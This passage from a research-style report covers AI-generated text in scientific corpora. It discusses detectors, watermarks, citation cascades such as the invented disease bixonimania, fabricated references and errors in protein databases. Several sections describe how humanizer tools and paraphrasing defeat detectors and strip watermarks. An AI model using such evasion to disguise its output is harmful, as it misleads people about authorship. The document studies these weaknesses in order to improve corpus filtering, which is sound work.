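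*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) measured that growth in 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots. It estimates that the share of pages with AI-generated or AI-edited text was close to zero before 2022 and reached about 24% in August 2026. Since January 2025 the share has risen by about eight percentage points a year. The study calibrates its detectors by assuming that early snapshots contain little AI text, so it cannot independently confirm that they do. The assumption is reasonable because few people had access to a capable language model at the time.

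Selecting trusted websites from a recent crawl is a poor substitute for using an old crawl. AI text is less common on university and government sites than on commercial ones, but Visokay and colleagues estimate that 11.6% of pages contain AI text even on the few hundred most central websites, which include Harvard and the Internet Archive.

The date of a snapshot has to be the date its documents were collected or registered, not the date printed on them. A developer who built a "pre-2022" corpus by selecting papers by their stated year would have included many of the backdated Zenodo records that Brzozowski and Chung found. Selecting by registration date excludes those records, but it also excludes some genuine old papers that were registered late.

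The main drawback of a frozen snapshot is that it contains no later science. In October 2026, a corpus that ends in November 2022 lacks almost four years of experiments, including those that overturned earlier findings. It also lacks later retractions, unless the developer adds them. A world model trained only on this corpus would have no evidence about a drug first tested in 2024, and it might repeat with high confidence a result that other laboratories have since failed to reproduce.

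A snapshot may be more useful for comparison than as the whole training corpus. A developer could train one model on the snapshot and another on the snapshot plus later papers, then look for claims to which the second model assigns a much higher probability. If the later papers include a new experiment, the increase may be justified. If they contain only reviews and citations, as in the gene example, the increase probably comes from repetition rather than new evidence. The comparison would require a second training run and someone to read the papers behind each suspicious claim, so it would be practical only for important claims.

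## Tests of detectors for AI-written scientific text

A corpus frozen in 2022 lacks recent science, so a developer may prefer to collect new papers and remove the ones that a model wrote. This requires a detector, a program that classifies a single document as written by a person or a model. Word counts across a collection can estimate how many papers AI affected but can't identify which ones.

Two rates describe a detector's accuracy. The true-positive rate, or recall, is the share of AI-written documents that it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of human-written documents that it flags. Most detectors give each document a score and flag those above a threshold that the user picks. Lowering the threshold flags more AI-written documents but also more human-written ones, so a true-positive rate means little without the false-positive rate.

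### Classifiers, likelihood tests and watermarks

Pangram, a widely used commercial detector, is a classifier trained on labelled examples of human and AI text. In *SnapJudge*, Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) built a classifier for mathematical papers. They took proofs and paragraphs from arXiv papers submitted between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT's release. For each passage, they gave one of 15 language models the rest of the paper and asked it to write the missing part in the same style. They trained the classifier to tell the two versions apart, then set its threshold so that it flagged 0.1% of about 350,000 other human-written passages. SnapJudge reads an image of the page, because extracting text from a PDF scrambles the formulas.

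A likelihood test needs no labelled examples. In DetectGPT, which Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2023, a language model calculates the probability p of a text x and of many slightly reworded versions x′. The score is

log p(x) − average of log p(x′)

Language models tend to produce wording that they assign a high probability, so small changes to their text usually lower that probability. Changes to human text lower it less consistently, so in DetectGPT a large drop suggests AI text. Two later tests, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, compare a text's likelihood under different language models.

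A watermark is a pattern that the provider must add while the model generates the text. SynthID-Text, from Google DeepMind, uses a secret key and the preceding tokens (generally four, according to *Watermarking* (2026)) to give each possible next token a score that looks random. In a simplified version with scores of 0 and 1, it draws two candidates from the model's usual probabilities and keeps the one with the higher score. If the candidates are different tokens, the one kept scores 1 three times out of four. If they are the same token, it scores 1 only half the time, as in unwatermarked text. Someone with the key can later calculate a passage's average score.

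If the two candidates differ for half of the tokens, watermarked text scores 0.625 on average and other text 0.5. Over 200 tokens, this gap is 3.5 times the standard error, so it would rarely occur by chance. Over 50 tokens, it is only 1.8 times the standard error. Factual passages also give the model fewer choices. As Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains, only one word can correctly complete the title of Newton's *Principia Mathematica*, so the watermark cannot affect that word.

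### Text that nobody has altered

Detectors do well on abstracts that come straight from a model. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on 200 human texts and 200 texts from recent models, including research abstracts. Neither made an error. With only 200 human texts, the false-positive rate could still be up to about 1.5%, but larger tests suggest that Pangram's is much lower. When Visokay and colleagues ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 pages from early web crawls, it flagged two.

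*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) used 642 published abstracts from chemistry, computer science, political science and theology to test the detectors Pangram and GPTZero. Neither detector flagged any of the 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Pangram flagged 97% of the new abstracts that Gemini 3 Flash wrote from the full articles, and GPTZero flagged about 85%.

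AI-written mathematical text is harder to detect. Huang and colleagues measured how often detectors working from the PDF caught passages by five frontier models. Every figure is for a false-positive rate of 0.1%, except those based on Pangram's own labels.

| Detector | Prose | Proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Pangram 4, own labels | 69.4% | 32.4% |
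| Pangram 4, threshold reset | 87.1% | 65.6% |
| SnapJudge | 92.8% | 91.8% |

The likelihood tests are useless here. SnapJudge had an advantage because it was trained on the same kind of passages from the same models, while Pangram's developers had left mathematical prompts out of their own evaluation.

A detector also has to work on text from models released after it was trained. Huang and colleagues simulated this by leaving one model at a time out of the training data for a smaller version of SnapJudge. Its detection rate on the missing model's text was 81% for both proofs and prose, compared with 88% for proofs and 85% for prose when the training data included every model. This is a fairly small loss, though a future model may differ more from the rest than these four did. The *AINL-Eval 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a competition to detect AI-generated Russian scientific abstracts, included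 unfamiliar subjects and models. The best entry correctly classified 91% of the development set and 86% of the test set.

For full papers, *Science or Slop?* (2026) used pairs of one AI-generated and one human-written paper, so guessing would be right half the time. The detector Binoculars identified the AI paper in 69% of pairs, and AI reviewers that read the full text did no better. Measures of how well the steps of a paper's reasoning connect were right in up to 90.5% of pairs. This last result is promising, but a developer filtering a corpus has to judge papers one by one, and pairwise accuracy doesn't show how often human-written papers would be wrongly flagged as AI-generated.

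General-purpose language models have also become good detectors. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave models a single document and a prompt, with no tools or examples. Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 each identified 97% of the wholly AI-written texts in a collection of 24 datasets that includes peer reviews and academic writing, with a false-positive rate of about 0.01% on English human-written texts. One of the researchers works for Pangram's developer. The researchers excluded non-English texts and some messy web pages from the false-positive test, but a real crawl would contain both.

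### Edited and disguised text

Karr and colleagues also had Gemini rewrite the abstracts to improve the prose and make it sound more human. Pangram flagged 64% of the rewritten abstracts from 2013 to 2015, and GPTZero flagged 38%. People had done all the research and written the original abstracts. But the prompt asked for at least some changes, so the result may not apply to authors who only use a model to correct grammar.

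Karr and colleagues then put the AI-written and AI-edited abstracts through Undetectable AI, a commercial "humanizer" that rewords text to evade detectors, after which neither detector flagged more than 4% of them. They did not check whether the abstracts kept their scientific meaning. Even so, a developer who relied on Pangram would discard most of the human-written abstracts that a model had edited, while keeping nearly all the AI-written abstracts that had been reworded with a humanizer.

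Flag rates also differed by field for recent abstracts that Karr and colleagues had not altered. Pangram flagged 2% of abstracts in chemistry and 27% in theology. Theologians may use AI more, or the detector may react to their vocabulary, since scores rose with the share of long and academic words. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing how each abstract was written.

Huang and colleagues added a third category for human text that a model had polished. On their own test passages, SnapJudge almost never mistook polished text for AI-generated text, but it classed 69% of the polished proofs as purely human. On arXiv papers, a version that reads the source files classed at most 1.1% of passages in any month as polished and up to 31.1% as AI-generated. Huang and colleagues conclude that people now commonly use models for more than polishing. Another possibility is that the detector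 misses real polishing, which may involve several rounds of changes by author and model, because it was trained on single automatic rewrites.

#### Writers whose first language is not English

There is little recent evidence on whether detectors treat non-native English speakers fairly. *DACTYL* (2025) notes that early detectors were biased against them. Karr and colleagues warn of the same risk but did not test for it. Other studies report near-zero false-positive rates but do not separate native from non-native writers, and a detector that is accurate overall could still make most of its few mistakes on one group.

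Even a detector without this bias would flag many of their papers if they use AI to translate them. Anthropic says that a translation by Claude carries Claude's watermark because Claude chose every word, though the author may have done all the science. Pangram 4 caught 71% of non-English AI text in a benchmark that Visokay and colleagues used, so a filtered multilingual corpus would keep more AI text than an English one.

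#### How watermarks hold up

Rewording also makes watermarks harder to detect. According to Clubic's *L’UE impose un marquage pour les contenus générés par IA*, OpenAI reports that its textGrain system detects about 95% of watermarked 400-token passages and about 80% of 200-token passages. Replacing 10% of the words with synonyms cut detection from 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% cut it to 17%.

*AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) detected SynthID's watermark in only 20% of watermarked texts, and one paraphrase removed it from 58 of the 59 texts where it had been found. SynthID did better in *ByteMark* (2026), where watermarked and human texts still had clearly different scores after random deletion or insertion of 15% of the words. But the paper cautions that a good separation of scores does not guarantee a high detection rate at a threshold chosen for unedited text. Random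 deletions also make a text worse, which a paraphrase need not do.

Watermark coverage may be a bigger problem for scientific corpora. European Union law has required providers to mark generated text only since August 2026, with a transition period until December 2 for older systems, so most AI-assisted papers from earlier years have no watermark. Anthropic's key detects only Claude's text, and Clubic reports that OpenAI marks text only for users in the EU and gives its detector only to approved researchers and organisations. A developer would need access to every provider's detector, and anyone who runs a model with public weights can leave the watermark out. Search Engine Journal's *What A Claude Watermark Can & Can't Tell You About Authorship* reports that the voluntary code supporting the law also exempts free-form text under 200 tokens. This exemption would cover many short abstracts.

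### Five rounds of paraphrase

A chatbot's claim is usually reworded several times as it passes into a review, a citation and a summary. In *The Erosion of LLM Signatures*, Shahriar, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2025) tested whether classifiers can still recognise an AI-made research idea after such rewording.

One study used 846 computer science papers from 2017 to 2021. Language models extracted the research problem from each paper and proposed a new solution, so every problem had a human idea and an AI idea. Language models then summarised both, so the human ideas were also in AI-written prose. The summaries were paraphrased over four more stages, with some versions brief, some technical and some for readers without expertise.

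Classifiers scored highly on the summaries but did little better than guessing by the last stage. The best classifier's F1 score, which combines recall with precision (the share of flagged items that are AI-made), fell from 92.3 to 63.2. A coin toss would score about 50. The average drop across all classifiers and training set-ups was 25.4 points. Paraphrases for non-experts were the hardest to classify, perhaps because they leave out technical detail.

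The high initial score may exaggerate how recognisable AI ideas are. The human summaries describe finished work, while the AI ones propose work not yet done, so a classifier could partly be separating reports from plans. In Shahriar and colleagues' printed example, the paper's summary introduces a named dataset, and the AI idea describes what "we plan" to collect. The study also covers only one field and uses models and classifiers that are now old. It shows that these classifiers could no longer detect the trace, but a stronger detector might still find it.

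### Whether detection must eventually fail

Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, argue that detection gets harder as AI text approaches human text. Their theorem uses the total variation distance, TV, between the two. For any set of texts, one can compare the probability that a human-written text falls in it with the probability that an AI-written text does, and TV is the largest difference over all such sets. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if no text could come from both. The theorem limits a detector's AUROC, the probability that it gives a random AI text a higher score than a random human text:

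AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

With a TV of 0.9 the limit is 0.995, with 0.5 it is 0.875, and with 0.1 it is 0.595, hardly better than guessing.

The theorem holds for any two distributions and any detector that judges one text at a time, but it does not imply that TV will shrink. Sadasivan and colleagues base that claim on their own estimates, in which TV fell as language models became more advanced, and on the argument that someone trying to avoid detection can use a model to imitate human writing. They acknowledge that a watermark can keep TV high.

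Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, reply that a detector can often examine more than one text, such as all the posts from a Twitter account. If n passages are independent and all come from the same source, small differences add up, and the total variation distance between whole collections approaches 1 exponentially fast. A standard bound is

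TV_n ≥ 1 − (1 − TV²)^(n/2)

*Who Wrote This?* (2026) explains that if human and AI texts are equally common, a detector's lowest possible error rate is (1 − TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of human and AI text. With a TV of 0.1, even the best possible detector misclassifies 45% of single passages. When it judges 500 passages from the same source together, the distance between the distributions of such sets, TV_n, is at least 0.92, and the best possible error rate is at most about 4%.

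The argument that more text makes detection easier assumes that single passages by people and by models differ at least slightly. It also requires enough passages from one source, and many papers mix sentences written by people and models. Sentences in a paper also depend on one another. In *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), Chakraborty and colleagues give a version of the theorem for dependent text, in which more text helps only if it adds information. *Who Wrote This?* similarly points out that length alone does not guarantee an error rate near zero.

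Both theorems are correct, but neither establishes how far apart human and AI text are. The 2026 tests suggest that the distance is still large for unaltered text, even in a single abstract. The humanizer result shows only that two particular detectors failed, and a better one might still catch the reworded abstracts. The result therefore gives little support to Sadasivan and colleagues, whose theorem limits every possible detector.

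### Cleaning a corpus of a million papers

Suppose a developer collects a million papers, and language models wrote the full text of 10% of them. A detector with 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate removes 80,000 of the 100,000 AI-written papers and 9,000 of the 900,000 human-written papers. Of the 911,000 papers that remain, 20,000 (about 2.2%) are AI-written.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. The strict detector in the table has 97% recall and a 0.01% false-positive rate, close to what Desai and colleagues measured. In the polished case, models have polished half of the human papers, and the detector flags 64% of those, as Pangram did with the older abstracts. In the disguised case, recall falls to 4%.

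| Case | Human papers removed | AI papers left | AI share of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 9,000 | 20,000 | 2.2% |
| Strict detector | 90 | 3,000 | 0.3% |
| Half of human papers polished | 292,500 | 20,000 | 3.2% |
| All AI papers disguised | 9,000 | 96,000 | 9.7% |

Polishing does far more damage than ordinary false positives. The developer loses almost a third of the human papers, which leaves the AI share higher than in the original example.

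Filtering can still be worthwhile against some harms of generated data. In the regression formula of Dohmatob and colleagues, the lasting error is proportional to the square of the synthetic share. Cutting that share from 10% to 2.2% would therefore reduce the error to about a twentieth, if the surviving AI papers are no worse than the ones removed.

### Authorship of the text and origin of the claim

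A perfect text detector would have let the untested gene claim into the corpus, because people wrote the review and both papers that cite it. It would also pass a report that a researcher wrote herself about a statistical analysis that a model designed and ran. But if a laboratory tested the gene and had a model write up its measurements, the detector would remove the only document with new evidence.

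The SnapJudge paper is an example of sound work that such a filter might discard. Its authors state that they designed the experiments and checked all the results, while Claude models helped with the code, polished most of the main text and drafted most of the appendix. They add that some ideas came from discussions with AI. Labelling the whole paper "human" or "AI" would leave out most of this information.

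A detector's score is also weak evidence of whether a claim is true. Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol judge whether the proofs in a sample were correct. Their detectors flagged correct AI proofs almost as often as incorrect ones, and flagged none of the human proofs that GPT-5.6 Sol judged incorrect. A detector of authorship should behave this way, but its score is therefore a poor guide to which proofs a world model should treat as correct.

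#### Detecting who had the idea

Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026) built *IdeaLens*, a detector for the source of a document's ideas, which they define as what the author decided to say. A language model first reduces the document to an outline, a list of items such as "evaluation" with a short description of each. For training, another step paraphrases the outline to remove the original wording. IdeaLens then learns to predict whether the document came from a person or a model.

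IdeaLens mostly distinguished AI ideas from AI text. When models wrote abstracts based on human-written ones, it flagged 8% as having AI ideas, while Pangram 4 flagged 96% as AI text. In the opposite test, 17 computer science students and faculty members wrote 50 short stories from AI-made outlines. IdeaLens flagged 68% of these stories and Pangram 4 flagged 8%. Desai and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the AI ideas in 98% of such stories, while Gemini 4 Argon did so in 30%.

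These results may not apply to the gene review. In a story written from an AI outline, the whole plot comes from the AI, whereas the review may contain one suggestion from a model among forty findings that the researcher chose herself. The review's outline would look human, and even a correct label for the whole document would not identify the suggestion.

Even perfect labels of which claims came from AI would not show how well each claim is supported. A developer who removed every AI-originated claim would lose theorems with valid Lean proofs and genes that a laboratory had confirmed, but would keep people's unaided guesses. To weigh a claim, a world model needs information on which measurement, computation or proof supports it, and whether other documents that repeat the claim rely on the same evidence.

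## Case reports of invented claims gaining citations

An unsupported claim can gain sources without anyone meaning to deceive. Randall Munroe, who draws the web comic xkcd, named this process citogenesis in November 2011. In his comic, someone adds an invented fact to Wikipedia, and a hurried journalist copies it into a news story. A Wikipedia editor then finds the story and cites it as support. Later writers who check the fact find a source for it, and their own articles become further sources.

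The Casio F-91W, a cheap digital watch, came out in 1989, but in 2009 someone put the year 1991 into its Wikipedia article. The BBC repeated 1991 in an article two years later. People who asked repeatedly got confirmation of 1989 from primary sources, but the error was hard to remove because Wikipedia editors usually treat the BBC as reliable. They restored the correct year only after KSNV, a Las Vegas television station, covered the mistake in 2019, which gave them an article to cite.

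If the BBC's writer took the year from Wikipedia, the BBC article added no evidence, but its readers could not tell. Better evidence was available all along, but in a form that Wikipedia's editors could not easily cite. A world model trained on published text could make the same mistake, because a manufacturer's private answer never reaches its training data.

### Citation networks before chatbots

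Scientists can build up an unfounded claim in the same way without Wikipedia or AI. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, a 2009 BMJ paper, the Harvard neurologist Steven Greenberg traced a claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. The claim was that patients' muscles produce β-amyloid, the protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein then injures the muscles. Greenberg collected all 242 English-language papers in PubMed that addressed the claim, and found 675 citations between them and 220,553 citation paths that supported it.

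The number of citation paths multiplies with each generation of papers. Suppose two reviews cite one laboratory paper, four later papers each cite both reviews, and eight newer papers each cite all four of those. That makes 2 + 8 + 32 = 42 citations, but there are 8 × 4 × 2 = 64 paths from the newest papers to the laboratory paper, all leading to the same experiment.

Greenberg found that authors tended not to cite papers that refuted or weakened the claim, which he called citation bias. They also spread it through papers that contained no data on it, which he called amplification, and invented support, for example by citing a hypothesis as though it were a fact. Some cited papers did not address the claim, and he called these references dead-end citations. He found the same distortions in grants funded by the US National Institutes of Health, in some cases as part of the argument for funding.

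A world model could in principle undo amplification by counting each experiment once. Citation bias would do it little harm if the neglected papers were in its corpus, because it could find them without citations. Invented support is harder to undo because the model would have to compare the citing sentence with the cited paper, which may be missing from the corpus or may have lost its tables when converted to text.

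Greenberg studied a single claim, so his numbers do not show how common the problem is. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a similar pattern in surgery. It maps the citations in 51 follow-up studies of patients who had operations to remove bowel cancer that had spread to the lungs. An article that questioned whether the operation works received only two citations in the network, while studies by the operation's supporters cited one another heavily. The review is hardly neutral, since it calls this a "frenzy of mutual citation" among "believers". The 51 studies contain data on real patients, and the citation pattern alone cannot show whether those data justify the operation.

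Missing citations can mislead in the opposite way, by making dependent sources look independent. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* maps the documents that repeat common statistics on irrigation's water use and its contribution to food production. It traces each citation chain to its end and counts how many end at a document that either states the number without a source or does not contain the claim.

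Its network for the food statistic has 764 documents but only 660 citations. Each citation can join at most two separate groups of documents, so there must be at least 104 groups with no citations between them. A model that relied on the citation graph might count these groups as independent sources, even though a document that cites no source may have copied its number from any earlier one.

### Bixonimania, an invented eye disease

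Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a disease to show her students how text on the web ends up in a chatbot's answers, as she explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. The disease, bixonimania, supposedly causes sore eyes and pink eyelids in people exposed to too much blue light from screens. Its name is a clue that it is fake, because doctors use the ending "-mania" only in psychiatry.

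The name "bixonimania" first appeared on March 16, 2024, in a post on Medium. On April 26, the server Preprints.org posted a paper about it, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues, 2024). The paper claimed to analyse millions of images, estimated that the disease affected 1 person in 90,000 and reported a program that detected it with 92% accuracy. None of the listed authors exists, and the lead author's name translates roughly as "lying loser".

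On May 6, the server added *Bixonimania* (2024), a report of a supposed randomised trial. According to its methods section, the researchers recruited "fifty made-up individuals". The paper names the "Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation" as a funder, "for its work in advanced trickery", and describes the work as part of a larger initiative from the University of Fellowship of the Ring.

The abstract contains fewer warnings and never mentions that the participants are made up. A specialist might still notice that it gives blue light a wavelength of 500 to 700 nanometres, which is mostly green to red, and describes patients with skin types Q and Z, on a scale that runs from I to VI. The reference list makes the disease look older than it is by citing two papers dated 2023 with bixonimania in their titles, which the team almost certainly invented as well.

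Chatbots were already describing bixonimania in April 2024, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on a report by Chris Stokel-Walker in *Nature*. Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched it. Some of these answers were to questions that named the disease, and others were to questions about discoloured eyelids. When Osmanovic Thunström described only symptoms, the chatbot first suggested conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies. It suggested bixonimania only after she ruled those out and mentioned long hours in front of a screen.

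A study of dark skin around the eyes, published in the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus*, then cited the fake research and presented bixonimania as an emerging condition. *Cureus* retracted the study on March 30, 2026, eight days before *Nature* published its report. On April 10, Preprints.org withdrew the supposed trial by Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024), *Bixonimania*, citing "fabricated and non-authentic content". By then it had been online for 23 months.

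Osmanovic Thunström says the *Cureus* paper made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real, because a peer-reviewed journal now mentioned it. For a world model, this would be the most important result of the experiment, but she doesn't describe measuring it. Developers also released new models and changed how their chatbots search the web during those two years. To isolate the effect, someone would have to ask one model the same questions with and without access to the *Cureus* paper.

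#### Whether the chatbots learned it or looked it up

The answers from April 2024 almost certainly did not come from training. By the end of that month, the earliest blog post was about six weeks old and the first preprint had been online for four days. Developers usually take months to collect a corpus, train a model on it and release the model. A web search could have found the pages right away.

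Copilot may have described the disease as "intriguing and relatively rare" without searching, because a model can produce that phrase from the user's question alone. Gemini's answer is better evidence that a chatbot had found the planted text, because it mentioned blue light, which was part of the invention, provided the user hadn't mentioned it first.

*Scientific American* does not establish whether the chatbots' later answers came from training data or from web search. Osmanovic Thunström designed the experiment around the web archive Common Crawl, but she also points out that chatbots take in real-time information from the internet. To tell these apart, one could switch off web search and compare models whose training data ended before and after March 2024. Several chatbots began to give corrected answers after the *Nature* report, which fits retrieval, but developers may also have intervened.

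The experiment also made it easier for the invented claim to spread, because nobody else had written about bixonimania and a search for the name could find little except the team's own posts and preprints. A false sentence linking a real gene to a real disease would have to compete with everything else researchers have written about the gene or the disease. But it would not come with joke funders, so a careful reader would have much less reason to doubt it.

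### Vegetative electron microscopy

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", which describes a technique that does not exist, provides better evidence about training. It may come from a 1959 paper on bacterial cell walls, printed in parallel columns. According to Gizmodo, a program seems to have read straight across the page, joining two unrelated lines into one sentence.

The phrase may also have come from a translation error. The Persian words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot, and ZME Science mentions two faulty translations from Persian that contained the phrase. Both explanations could be right if the misread page put the phrase into digital archives and translators independently introduced it into newer papers.

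ZME Science counts at least 22 papers with the phrase, some of which have since been corrected or retracted. The Spanish newspaper *El País* also quoted the phrase in 2023. Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* reports that people who investigate scientific fraud treat it as a sign of paper mills, businesses that produce and sell fake papers. One paper from 2024 had an editor at the publisher Elsevier as its senior author. When Retraction Watch asked, Elsevier said it was "content" with the wording.

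Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced the nonsense phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" to AI training data. They gave language models the beginning of a passage and checked whether the models continued it with the phrase or something sensible. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, produced the phrase, but older models did not. The error persisted in later models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. According to Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real*, the team considers Common Crawl the likely source.

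GPT-3 had no web search, so it must have produced the phrase from its weights. This makes the case much stronger evidence about training than the bixonimania case. The evidence that the phrase came from Common Crawl is weaker. Older models may have failed to produce it because they were small, even if it was in their training data. GPT-3 was more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2, and larger models tend to memorise more rare text.

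A model that continues a passage with the phrase also doesn't necessarily assign a high probability to the statement that such a microscope exists. It might reproduce the words from a familiar passage and still answer correctly when a user asks about the method directly. For a world model, the answer to the direct question matters more.

It is less clear how the phrase got into the 22 papers. ZME Science suggests that chatbots supplied it when researchers asked for help with their drafts. That is plausible for recent papers, but the faulty translations are older than ChatGPT. Researchers may also have used translation software or copied an earlier paper, and a paper mill may have reused its own text. The phrase could therefore have entered the 22 papers from many separate sources or only two or three.

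Snoswell and colleagues call the phrase a "digital fossil" and consider such errors nearly impossible to remove from recorded knowledge. That seems too pessimistic for this phrase, because a developer can find every document that contains it with a text search. The search would also find articles that explain the mistake, which a good corpus should keep. The warning applies better to errors that nobody has noticed.

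The phrase is traceable because hardly anyone would write something so strange by chance. Mapmakers have added fictitious streets to their maps for the same reason, to catch people who copied them. A sentence that says a gene affects a disease is harder to trace, because two researchers could write it independently and a model could infer it from other papers. If a later model completed that sentence, the completion would not show which document the model had learned from.

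### Invented references in biomedical papers

References are easier to check than claims, because a program can look up whether the cited paper exists. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues did this in an audit that *The Lancet* published in May 2026. HealthDay (2026) reports that their system scanned 2,471,758 open-access papers published between January 2023 and February 2026, which contained 125.6 million references. The researchers checked the 97.1 million references that had a PubMed identifier, the number PubMed assigns to each paper it indexes, and excluded the other 23%.

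The Decoder reports that 4,046 references across 2,810 papers were flagged as fabricated, which is about one paper in 880 over the whole period. The rate rose from one paper in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

The share of affected papers therefore rose about tenfold. Several articles, including CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, report a twelvefold increase, probably because they count references instead of papers. At the 2026 rate, a training corpus of a million new biomedical papers would include about 3,600 with at least one fabricated reference that this system could detect.

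The true number is probably higher. According to Practical Neurology, the researchers estimated the system's precision but not its recall, so they do not know how many fabricated references it missed. The system also checked only references with a PubMed identifier. A nonexistent paper has no identifier of its own, so many invented references may well be among the 23% that the audit excluded.

Topaz and colleagues could not determine who or what invented the references, but they mention paper mills, deliberate misconduct and careless use of AI as possible causes. The timing suggests that chatbots contributed, since the increase came as their use spread, and language models are known to invent references. But paper mills also use chatbots, so these causes overlap, and the audit does not show how many of the 4,046 references came from a model.

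A sentence can be true even if its reference is invented. A researcher may know a well-established fact, ask a chatbot for a source and get one that doesn't exist. A model trained on the resulting paper would learn a true statement with a false source. An invented reference is more dangerous when it makes a doubtful statement look tested. The Decoder reports that researchers worry about affected papers that shape clinical guidelines, where a nonexistent study could influence how doctors treat patients.

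#### Whether later authors cite them again

Citogenesis would require later authors to cite the invented references too. The published totals show how many papers contain an invented reference, but not how often one spreads. Search engines could help these references spread. Google Scholar creates entries for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists, so an author who looks up an invented title may find an entry for it and conclude that the paper exists.

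If two papers cite the same invented reference, the second author may have copied it from the first, or both may have got it from the same chatbot. Language models repeat their inventions, as the recurring names of invented authors show. The two papers are not independent in either case, but only copying would mean that the reference had spread through the literature. The authors' drafts or chat logs could show which happened, but journals rarely receive either.

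According to Practical Neurology, a commentary on the audit recommends that journals check references automatically when authors submit a paper, and that publishers screen papers already in print. These checks would take little effort and reliably catch citations to papers that do not exist. They would not have stopped the bixonimania citation, because the preprint existed and anyone could look it up. They would also miss Greenberg's dead-end citations, where a real paper does not support the claim. To catch those, someone, or a good enough model, would have to read the cited work.

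### How much of the loop the cases cover

Each case covers a different part of the route from a model's own hypothesis to a later model's greater confidence in it:

| Case | Origin of the error | Appearance in research papers | Evidence that a model learned it in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bixonimania | Researchers, on purpose | Two preprints and at least one journal article | Weak, because chatbots could search the web |
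| Vegetative electron microscopy | A misread page, a translation error or both | At least 22 papers | Strong for GPT-3 |
| Fabricated references | Probably chatbots in many cases | 2,810 papers found | Not examined in the audit |

Fabricated references probably show model output entering the literature, and the microscopy phrase shows an error in digitised text entering a model's weights. Together they show that both steps from one model to a later one can happen, but with different errors. Nobody in these cases started with a hypothesis that a model had proposed, or measured how much a later model's confidence in it rose.

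The cases are also poor evidence of how often invented claims get cited in published papers. People noticed them because they were absurd or because a program could check them. An ordinary false claim about a gene would attract much less attention, so there are probably far more cases than the known ones. But failed attempts also go unrecorded. Osmanovic Thunström suspects that reviewers stopped other manuscripts that cited bixonimania, which nobody outside those journals would know. Of the AI-related cases, only the reference audit has a known total number of papers from which to calculate a rate, and it measures fabricated references, not false claims.

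To document a full loop, a researcher would need the chat in which a model first proposed a claim and would have to compare models trained with and without the papers that repeat it. Developers of open models could train both versions. The chats are harder to get because usually only the user and the company that runs the chatbot have access to them.

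## Machine-made predictions in scientific databases

Biologists store machine predictions and laboratory results in the same databases, and later predictions have often built on earlier ones. UniProt, the most widely used database of protein functions, held 203,130,941 entries in January 2026, according to DDBJ's *UniProt Release 2026_01* (2026). Expert curators had reviewed 574,627 of them (about 0.3%), which form a section called Swiss-Prot. Programs annotate the rest, which form a section called TrEMBL. According to *UniRule*, a paper on one of these programs, there is no prospect of determining the functions of most TrEMBL proteins by experiment.

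### Annotation by similarity

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. Suppose a laboratory sequences a new bacterium. A program finds its genes, translates each into a protein and searches a database for the most similar string. If the best match is labeled "mandelate racemase", the name of an enzyme, the new protein gets that label too.

This often works, because proteins with a common ancestor tend to do similar jobs. It can fail when a gene has duplicated and one copy has taken on a new task. The two proteins, called paralogs, may look very alike, but a difference of a few amino acids can change which molecule an enzyme acts on.

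If the matching entry was wrong, the new entry will be wrong too, and it may become the best match for the next protein. In *Propagation, detection and correction of errors using the sequence database network*, Goudey, Geard and colleagues (2022) point out that databases often don't record where a program got an annotation. Someone who finds an error then has trouble tracing its origin and has to correct many records, often in several databases.

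In one case, a spelling mistake made the copying visible. *Annotation inconsistencies beyond sequence similarity-based function prediction* reports 99 protein entries with the description "Putaitve", a misspelling of "putative". Of these, 62 fall into eight families of similar proteins, as one would expect if programs had copied the description within each family. The annotations may still be correct, but they were clearly not all made independently.

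A single wrong entry can also cause a high-confidence error. *Probabilistic annotation of protein sequences based on functional classifications* describes a method that assigned a protein, with a probability of 1, to the wrong one of two closely related enzyme classes. Swiss-Prot listed a very similar protein under the wrong class, although the publication behind that entry supported the right one. After the researchers corrected the entry, the method classified the first protein correctly.

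### The percolation model

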